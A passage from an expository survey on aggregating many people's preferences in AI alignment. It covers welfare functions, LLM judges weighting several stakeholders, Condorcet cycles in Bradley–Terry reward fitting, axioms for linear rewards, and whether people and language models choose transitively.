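Averaging over uncertain futures requires more of the utilities. Suppose one policy gives the worst-off citizen a utility of 1 or 9 with equal probability, and another guarantees the worst-off citizen a utility of 4. The first policy has the higher expected minimum, 5 against 4. If we take the square root of everyone's utility, both policies score 2. This change never affects how the minimum ranks two certain states, but it can change how the expected minimum ranks risky policies. Unless q = 1, the definition also conflicts with Harsanyi's condition, as it does for candidates D and the coin toss.

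The definition also combines utilities separately at each moment. Suppose an alternating policy gives two citizens utilities of (1, 9) in the first year and (9, 1) in the second, while a constant policy gives them (4, 4) in both years. Without discounting, the yearly geometric means add up to 6 for the alternating policy and 8 for the constant one. If we first add up each citizen's utility over time, the alternating policy gives each citizen 10 and the constant policy gives each 8. Vamplew and colleagues describe this second approach, in which a system applies a non-linear welfare function to accumulated rewards. Someone who thinks that a good year can make up for a bad one has reason to prefer this approach.

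Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy can come within a tolerance ε of the best possible score if the system has a sufficiently accurate model of society. The policy simulates the consequences of its actions and asks a sample of citizens for their utilities in the simulated states. For example, if utilities range from 0 to 1, q = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε is a tenth of the range of possible scores, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's predictions must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so no predicted probability can be wrong by more than 0.025 percentage points. The proof also requires the policy to simulate at least 640,000 outcomes for each action it considers. The theorem does not cover combining utilities by taking their minimum, because a sample of 1% of citizens has a 99% chance of missing a single worst-off person.

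They accept that such models are unattainable and propose a weaker guarantee. A filter allows an action only if its estimated score is high enough to show that a good future remains possible afterwards. But if the model is inaccurate, the filter blocks almost everything. With the same range and discount factor, no action passes once the bound on the KL divergence exceeds about 0.004, even if the required level of future welfare is zero, a level that every action meets.

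### One judge for several stakeholders

Developers often use a language model as a judge to give each response an overall score. If a response affects several people, the judge has to estimate how well it serves each person and decide how much weight to give each of them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* that the weighting makes the scores unstable, because the judge's implicit weights change from one evaluation to the next.

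In one example, a judge scored a travel plan for five people, rating their satisfaction at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6 out of 10. With the judge's average weights for this plan, the score would have been about 4.4. In one evaluation, it gave more weight to the two least satisfied travellers, which lowered the score to 3.7.

To explain when this matters, Zheng and colleagues model the judge's weights as the intended weights plus random errors that add up to zero. If there are n stakeholders and the errors follow the same distribution for each, the errors in the weights contribute

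n²/(n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of utilities across stakeholders)

to the variance of the score. For example, if two stakeholders have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the weights shift by 0.05, the score changes by 0.04. If both have the same utility, it does not change at all. Averaging many evaluations removes the randomness, but what remains is the judge's average weights, which may differ from those the developer wants.

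Three judges scored 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. Each plan had 55 versions that differed only in presentation, such as the order in which the text discussed the travellers. A judge with stable standards would give all versions of a plan the same score. For one plan, changing the order of the travellers moved Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Across all three judges, the variance for plans of medium and high quality rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. For low-quality plans, it fell from 0.86 to 0.25, perhaps because their scores were near the bottom of the scale.

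Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of scoring the plans. The table shows the variance of Gemini-3-Flash's scores for plans of medium and high quality. The last three rows use the same estimates of each traveller's satisfaction and differ only in the weights.

| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Five aspects of quality with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
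| Checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Satisfaction of each traveller, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction of each traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Satisfaction of each traveller, DecompR weights | 0.64 | 0.75 |

DecompR, their own method, sets the weights before evaluating any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet. It scores the difficulty of each traveller's hard requirements, preferences and conflicts with others, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In their illustration, travellers with difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If their utilities are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, the plan scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. The aim is to protect those who would lose most by joining the group instead of travelling alone, but the method does not calculate this loss. One drawback is that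 a traveller can gain influence by listing more requirements.

An evaluator then estimates each traveller's utility separately, using only that person's profile and the plan. Where possible, it uses facts that software can check, such as prices and opening times, and it uses a language model for softer preferences. Because the weights are fixed, all plans for the same request are judged by the same trade-offs.

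There is limited evidence that changing weights are the main problem. Changes in the weights accounted for only 2–7% of the variance in scores, although with eight travellers they moved a score by 14% of its standard deviation on average and by 38% or more in one case in twenty. Fixing the weights reduced the variance with eight travellers but made little difference with two. With five travellers, the DecompR weights gave the same variance as the judge's own weights.

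In the final experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model to plan group trips, using each scoring method in turn as the reward. The training method, GRPO, generates several plans for each request and reinforces those that score above the average for that request. They tested the models on 650 new tasks, three times each.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
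| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Five aspects of quality | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DecompR was the only reward that improved both measures. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from fixing the weights, because DecompR also estimates the utilities differently, and Zheng and colleagues did not train a model with the same estimates and equal weights. Compared with using one overall score, DecompR raised fairness by 2.7% on easy tasks and 11.2% on hard ones, while its gain in utility fell from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues' claim that the advantage grows as tasks get harder is therefore true only of fairness.

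Zheng and colleagues do not cite Debreu. They cite Harsanyi for the weighted sum, but they do not derive their utilities from choices between lotteries. The evaluator rates everyone's satisfaction on the same scale from 1 to 10, and the method treats an extra point as the same gain for each traveller. Neither Debreu's theorem nor Harsanyi's justifies this assumption, which makes the sum meaningful.

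### Counting ranks

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) uses only rankings. Its system has a language model propose strategies, simulates how stakeholders would rank them, and improves the highest-ranked ones over several rounds. It combines the rankings with a weighted Borda count. If there are k strategies, each stakeholder gives k − 1 points to the best, k − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the worst. The system multiplies each stakeholder's points by an influence weight and adds up the results for each strategy.

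A Borda count in effect assigns equally spaced utilities to the ranks and adds them up, so replacing the first stakeholder's utility of 3 with 9 does not change the result. But with equal weights, candidates A, B and C get 2 points each, whether both stakeholders like the compromise or both barely tolerate it. The developer chooses the influence weights, so the method does not settle how much influence each person should have.

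Arrow's theorem implies that a rule that uses only rankings and has no dictator must break one of the other conditions. The Borda count breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three stakeholders rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. With equal weights, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If we remove C, A beats B by 3 points to 2. Including C therefore changes the winner from A to B, even though all five stakeholders rank C below B. This could happen in Lark, which creates modified copies of successful strategies, because adding a slightly worse copy of B could change the winner in the same way.

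Voters can manipulate the Borda count, although Tanugula and colleagues describe it as robust to strategic manipulation. In the same example, if the three supporters of A falsely report A ≻ C ≻ B, then A wins with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule uses only rankings to choose a winner and at least three candidates can win, then either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

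Lark also stops being ordinal after the Borda count. It reduces the scores of long strategies by a percentage, then uses the differences between the resulting scores to set the probability of copying each strategy. The size of one strategy's lead over another therefore affects these probabilities, although it may depend only on how many other strategies rank between them.

In tests on 30 invented scenarios, language models acting as judges gave Lark an average of 29.4 out of 50, and 27.0 when simple averaging replaced the Borda count. The version with averaging cost $0.006 per task, compared with $0.016 for the full version, so the full version's extra computation may explain part of its higher score. The judges scored qualities such as feasibility and clarity, and no real stakeholders ranked the strategies.

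## Can one reward function represent many people's comparisons?

RLHF developers usually put comparisons from many annotators into one dataset and fit a single reward function to it, as if one person had made all the choices. Even if each annotator has a utility function, there may be no single function that agrees with their pooled choices.

### Three people and a majority cycle

Suppose a pharmacist, a nurse and a patient rank three responses to a question about combining two medicines. Response A explains the risk in full, B gives a one-line answer and C tells the patient to call the pharmacy.

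| Stakeholder | Ranking | Utilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | A ≻ B ≻ C | 3, 2, 1 |
| Nurse | B ≻ C ≻ A | 1, 3, 2 |
| Patient | C ≻ A ≻ B | 2, 1, 3 |

Three people can each have a utility function even when their majority preference has none. For example, one person ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the majority's preference would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the 1780s.

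Even with a cycle, a developer can add up the three utilities, which gives 6 for every response here. Such a sum is always a function of the response, but it requires utilities that are comparable between people. The cycle is a problem only if the reward must agree with the majority on every pair.

Dong and colleagues use the same pattern to show what goes wrong in the Bradley–Terry model. Each response beats the next with a frequency of 2/3, so the model requires r(A) − r(B) = ln 2, r(B) − r(C) = ln 2 and r(C) − r(A) = ln 2. These log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any reward function r,

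[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

Even without a cycle, a reward function may put the responses in the right order without matching every frequency, as happened with the nurse's choices between leaflets.

### When can a reward match every majority?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward function rank responses in the right order. It captures the pooled preference if r(x) > r(y) whenever a majority prefers x to y. They prove that, with finitely many responses and no tied votes, such a function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

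If majority preferences over a finite set of responses have no ties or cycles, one reward function can represent them. Without ties, the majority relation is complete. Without cycles, it is also transitive, because if majorities prefer x to y and y to z, a majority must also prefer x to z. The counting argument for finite sets then applies, so each response's reward can be the number of responses it beats.

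We only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose a longer cycle starts x, y, z. If a majority prefers z to x, then x, y and z form a cycle. If a majority prefers x to z, we can leave out y and still have a cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then ask how likely cycles are. They first assume impartial culture, under which each labeller's ranking is independent and every ranking is equally likely. With three labellers and three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle (about 5.6%). We can divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three. The rankings within different groups are independent, so with n responses the chance of avoiding a cycle is at most about (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and 99.6% for 300. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more labellers,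 this chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

The result extends to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Every response has a positive weight, and each labeller builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, no response is far better than another, and cycles again become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

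A growing number of labellers does not cause this result, although Dong and colleagues report it as if it did. With three responses and impartial culture, the chance of a cycle approaches only about 8.8% as the number of labellers grows. In the Luce model, more labellers can even remove cycles. A response with weight λ ranks above one with weight μ with probability λ/(λ + μ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with utility ln λ. So if the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, the majorities in a large enough group will almost certainly follow the weights, without any cycle. The cycles in this model come from asking a limited number of people about very many responses.

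Both models also assume that labellers' rankings are independent, but real labellers may fall into camps with similar views. Liu and colleagues report a simulation that avoids this assumption by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

If majority preferences form a cycle somewhere among thousands of responses, no reward can match every majority, but one may still match most of them and rank the best response first. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but majorities of 51–53% prefer a fourth response, called a Condorcet winner, to each of them. Best-of-n will choose correctly among the four as long as the reward ranks that response first. In the Luce model with bounded weights and three labellers, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n,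 where n is the number of responses, so one is unlikely to exist when there are many responses and few labellers.

### Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda count

The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda counts if every pair of responses is compared equally often and any response can receive any reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, credit this result to Anderson and colleagues (2009) and Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024).

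The proof uses the fact that, when the likelihood is maximized, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If r(x) > r(y), then under the model x is more likely than y to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat y. So x has more expected wins than y, and therefore more actual wins, which means a higher Borda count.

Fitting can therefore contradict the majority even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, three of the five stakeholders rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would represent the majority's ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C. But the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first, as it does under the Borda count.

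| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last. But the result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the developer collected no comparisons of B with C, the fit would put A first, with a reward ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than B's or C's.

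Fitting one reward function to pooled comparisons also does not maximise the sum of utilities. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B by 2 units of Bradley–Terry utility, one third prefer B to A by 6, and these units are comparable between people. B has the higher total utility, but A wins about 59% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward. This happens because a very strong preference changes how often a person chooses an option only slightly more than a strong one does.

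Developers can change the outcome by reweighting the loss. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe a 2025 proposal by Xiao and colleagues that weights each comparison by whether it agrees with the majority. This has the same effect as counting every comparison of a pair as a win for the response the majority prefers. In the example, A then beats both other responses, B beats one and C beats none, so the rewards follow the majority's ranking. Because A never loses, developers again have to limit the size of the rewards. The method ignores the size of each majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one.

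Another reweighting addresses near-copies of a response, which can change the winner of a Borda count. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) showed that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss makes the fitted rewards robust to such copies.

### Does a richer embedding help?

So far, any response could receive any reward, but a reward model that uses an embedding must give the same reward to responses with the same embedding. Dong and colleagues study how this constraint affects the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability the model gives to the observed choice). They split the amount by which this loss exceeds its lowest possible value into two terms.

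Let p be the share of pooled choices that favour one response over another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding. The probability that the reward model predicts is q. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q).

The first average, called the embedding loss, measures the information lost when the embedding merges different responses. The second, called the agreement cost, measures how far the reward is from matching the choices that remain visible.

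In their example, the three responses in a cycle have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we draw two responses at random with replacement, the best reward for each embedding gives the following losses.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Using only the first feature merges the first and third responses, which together win half their comparisons with the second, so the cycle is hidden. Adding the second feature reveals the cycle, but no reward function can match it.

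Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least

2e + (ℓ²/2) × P.

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², and ℓ is the log-odds of 1/2 + δ. P is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with frequency at least 1/2 + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very one-sided pair. The second term arises because the reward differences around a cycle add up to 0 and the log-odds do not, so the errors cannot all be small. With δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for the first feature alone and 0.012 for both, while the actual loss is 0.038 in each case.

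The paper states a similar bound for DPO with 8e in place of 2e. That bound cannot be right, because it would require a loss of at least 0.148 for the first feature alone, but equal rewards achieve 0.038.

As an embedding becomes richer, e falls or stays the same, while more cycles may become visible. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate embedding can be better than both the smallest and the largest. They tested this on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). For each size of embedding, they fitted one reward to each group of items that shared an embedding. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

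The agreement cost does rise with a larger embedding, but the lowest achievable total loss cannot. The theory assumes that a larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of a smaller one, so any reward that uses the smaller embedding is also available with the larger one and gives the same total loss. If the reward is fitted fully, the total can therefore only fall or stay the same, as in the table. Any increase in the experiments must come from something else, such as a fitting procedure that stopped before reaching the minimum. In the DPO experiments, the policy was fixed in advance and its implied rewards were averaged within each group, so they were not the best rewards for each embedding. The lower bound is consistent with this argument because it covers only rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than p̃, and under that restriction a larger embedding can rule out rewards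 that a smaller one allowed.

Dong and colleagues also consider repeated training, in which each round makes high-reward responses more common in the data. They prove that neither e nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only when all remaining responses to a prompt have the same reward. In a synthetic test with ten rounds, the total loss rose.

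### Linear rewards can contradict everyone

If all stakeholders prefer x to y, then x gets more Borda points than y, so Bradley–Terry fitting with unrestricted rewards and complete comparisons gives x the higher reward. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues (2024) showed that this can fail if the reward has to be a weighted sum of features. They assume that every stakeholder also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, and consider two conditions:

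- Pareto optimality: the reward follows every unanimous preference, as in Arrow's weak Pareto condition.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking, the reward produces that ranking.

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or many other convex losses, can violate both. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected.

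The construction uses responses that people disagree about to determine the weights, then adds a near-copy of one response. Everyone considers the copy slightly better than the original, but the weights give it a slightly lower score. Because the two are so similar, comparing them has almost no effect on the fit. Ge and colleagues used three responses and a near-copy of each, for a total of six. Hollender and Kraiczy reduced the total to four.

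In this example, which uses their four-response idea, two thirds of stakeholders care only about safety and one third care only about helpfulness. The safety and helpfulness scores are measured relative to response P.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0004 |
| R | 3 | −4 | 0.52 |
| S | 4 | −6 | 0.87 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, but P gets the higher reward. The fitted weights are about −0.18 for safety and −0.26 for helpfulness, although no stakeholder wants less of either. They are negative because the disputed pairs almost entirely determine the fit. For each of these pairs, two thirds of people share a preference (R over P, S over P and S over R), and the weights match the three frequencies as closely as possible. The choice between P and Q contributes about ln 2 to the loss for any weights of moderate size,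 so it has little effect on the fit.

Much larger weights would make Q's advantage count, but they would also predict near-certainty on the disputed pairs, where a third of people choose the other way. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget, and the comparisons that are most frequent, or between very different responses, most influence how it is divided. They show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with only one stakeholder.

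The error is tiny for P and Q but can be large for new responses. A response that scores 1 on both safety and helpfulness would be better than P for everyone, but its reward would be −0.44.

A linear reward function could satisfy both conditions here by putting all the weight on safety, which gives the majority's ranking S ≻ R ≻ Q ≻ P. The failure occurs because minimising the loss selects other weights, not because the function is linear.

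Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards do not remove the problem. For polynomials of degree k, they construct a counterexample with k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place k + 1 responses on each of k parallel lines, so that only one polynomial of that degree gives the best rewards, and this polynomial ranks a near-copy in the wrong order. They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer. A more flexible reward can succeed on any one of these examples, but for each fixed level of flexibility there is another example on which it fails.

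Large groups of annotators rarely all agree, so Pareto optimality has limited importance in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Without Pareto optimality, a response could be worse than another by every principle and still get a higher reward.

### Choosing the comparisons

Developers can change the data instead of the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. The guarantee then also covers responses that nobody has compared.

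A short calculation shows why this works for the Bradley–Terry loss. If z is the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + ln(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)).

Swapping the two responses does not change the second term, so that term does not depend on which response people chose. If the directions are evenly spread, its average depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector. For a given length, the average of z is largest when this vector points in the same direction as the average of the stakeholders' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The best reward therefore points in this direction, and it ranks x above y whenever every stakeholder prefers x to y.

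The heart transplant researchers computed this same average from separate estimates for each participant. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also averages individual weights, but without scaling them to the same length, to maximise the sum of people's utilities.

In the example, the average direction gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness, so the reward is proportional to 2 × safety + helpfulness. Q now gets a higher reward than P, but R and S tie even though two thirds of stakeholders prefer S. Evenly spread comparisons therefore do not guarantee majority consistency. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that secures both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy claim only Pareto optimality and show that majority consistency can fail.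 Their assumption that comparisons are evenly spread is an idealisation, since developers compare responses that a model actually writes, and the embeddings of these responses need not differ equally in all directions.

### Correcting individual rewards

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given. They add a separate correction ε to each response, so that its reward is the weighted sum of its features plus ε. They then look for the corrections with the smallest sum of absolute values that make the reward of x exceed that of y by at least a margin η whenever everyone, or a majority, prefers x to y. If there are Condorcet cycles, they first drop enough majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one. The minimisation is a linear programme and always has a solution.

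The size of the total correction is meaningful only relative to η. With all feature weights at zero, corrections spaced η apart can produce any ranking of m responses. Their total is η⌊m²/4⌋, so choosing a small η makes it as small as we like. These corrections are just an ordinary ordinal utility that ignores the features. A total of zero is more informative, because it means that the features alone satisfy all the constraints.

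Each correction applies to a single response, so new responses must be scored from the feature weights alone. Minimising the corrections can lead to poor weights. In one example, four responses have the values −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and the only voter ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. The corrections are smallest with a negative weight, which on its own gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight gets only two wrong but needs larger corrections. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which also adds a penalty for each pair that the weights alone fail to separate by the margin.

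Both methods were tested on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each of 500 cases, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method's feature weights reversed when no corrections were applied.

| Method | All | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
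| Corrections with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The new methods do much better on the measure they were designed for. But they were tested on the same preferences used to choose their weights, and each embedding has 768 features, so the results do not show how well the weights would rank new statements. The comparison also favours the new methods because Bradley–Terry weights are fitted to the size of each majority as well as its direction. Even so, the Bradley–Terry weights reversed only about one in 45 unanimous preferences, compared with more than one in five of the other majority preferences.

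## Do people and language models meet the theorem's conditions?

Methods for pooling comparisons usually assume that each person has a complete and transitive ranking. Debreu's theorems also assume this, along with continuity. Researchers can test some of these conditions by asking people to choose between options. They now run similar tests on language models, which developers use to judge responses and to stand in for stakeholders.

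### What choices can refute

If a person always gives the same answer to the same question, three choices that form a cycle show that her preferences are not transitive. But if her answers vary from day to day, a single cycle may be due to chance, so an experimenter has to repeat each question and compare how often she chooses each option.

Completeness is harder to test, because someone who must pick one of two options will do so even if she cannot compare them. Adding an answer such as "too close to call", as the heart transplant researchers did, doesn't solve the problem, because people may give that answer both when two options tie and when they cannot compare them.

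We can tell these cases apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose a patient will not choose between two treatments, and we then shorten the wait for one by a day, which she would welcome. If the treatments had tied, transitivity would make her prefer the improved one, so if she still will not choose, they did not tie. Fishburn's example of the allocation of funds has this form, with $955 as the small improvement on $950.

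No finite set of choices can show that someone's preferences are discontinuous. If the choices among finitely many lists of scores are complete and transitive, we can set each list's utility to the number of lists ranked below it, and some continuous function takes those values. For example, however many questions the ward manager answers, a utility function that rises steeply but continuously near the pass mark would fit the answers as well as one that jumps there.

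### Do people choose in cycles?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cycles. He used five gambles, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. The same person may notice the larger difference in chances between the first and last gambles and choose the smaller prize, which completes a cycle.

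Eight students took part in the main experiment and faced each pair 20 times. Tversky had selected them because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose in this way. His results are therefore evidence about whether such cycles occur, but not about how common they are.

Later researchers asked whether random variation could explain such patterns. Suppose a person's ranking changes from moment to moment but is always transitive and free of ties. At any moment, at most two of the statements "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a" can be true. The frequencies of the three choices must therefore satisfy

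p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2.

Frequencies of 0.8 for all three would refute this model, but frequencies of 2/3 would not. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used conditions of this kind to test transitivity. According to a brief review in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), people do report intransitive judgements, but mostly among options of nearly equal utility, and gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise.

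This suggests that a person's preferences are transitive at any one moment, but not that a single utility function describes them over time. Suppose someone switches equally often between the three rankings behind a Condorcet cycle. She has a utility function each time she chooses, but the options she chooses more often from each pair form a cycle, as a group's majority preferences can.

### Utility Engineering

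A language model's "preference" is a pattern in its answers and need not involve any experience of wanting. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and averaged the answers.

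There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so they did not ask about all of them. An algorithm repeatedly selected pairs that had similar estimated utilities and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. To the answers they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

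where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Coherence increased with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle. If a model had settled each pair by a single coin toss, we would expect 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. For more capable models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

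Part of this coherence may come from easy comparisons. The outcomes include receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model can rank these consistently without having a stable ranking of similar options. Comparing two competent responses, as a model judge does, is harder. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which cycles in model judges' preferences were concentrated on close pairs, and other research in which 85–90% of transitivity violations arose from ties.

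The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, and larger models chose more consistently when the same comparison appeared in different forms. But completeness allows indifference, so a person can have complete preferences without being decisive. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can also be decisive about options that it would otherwise decline to compare.

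### One noisy ranking or several?

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that one ranking is not enough. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

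Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The condition holds if each item has a fixed utility and each choice goes to the item with the higher utility after independent noise, with the same distribution for every item, is added. The models violated the condition by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases. When the researchers held the wording and order fixed, the violations remained statistically significant for every model and task.

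This does not by itself refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model allows the variance to differ between outcomes. Suppose a, b and c have mean utilities 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then a is chosen over b 84% of the time and b over c 60% of the time, but a is chosen over c only 69% of the time, which violates the condition.

The Thurstonian model does rule out cycles in which each option beats the next more than half the time, because in any pair the option with the higher mean wins more often. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They do not report how many such cycles there were.

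They propose that a model draws on several rankings. In their mixture, a ranking is drawn at random for each answer. The answer then either follows a Bradley–Terry model for that ranking or, with some probability, is a coin toss. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Source of choices | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
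|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – |

In most cases, the mixture predicted choices in pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, though the fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas was unreliable.

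A model whose answers fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Cities have a true order by population, yet it took more than two rankings to describe the answers of four of the seven models. Two of the rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities, while its main ranking placed Denver 41st. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion, and a mixture of rankings fitted to moral choices could reflect similar mistakes.

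The mixture also doesn't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B, it found only one ranking in the moral dilemmas, although the test with fixed wording and order had rejected a single ranking with uniform noise for every model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could be mistaken for several rankings.

### Choices about risk, medicine and money

Models can be more coherent on a narrow task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They swapped the order of the options in each menu and corrected for position in most of their tests. All 12 models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both.

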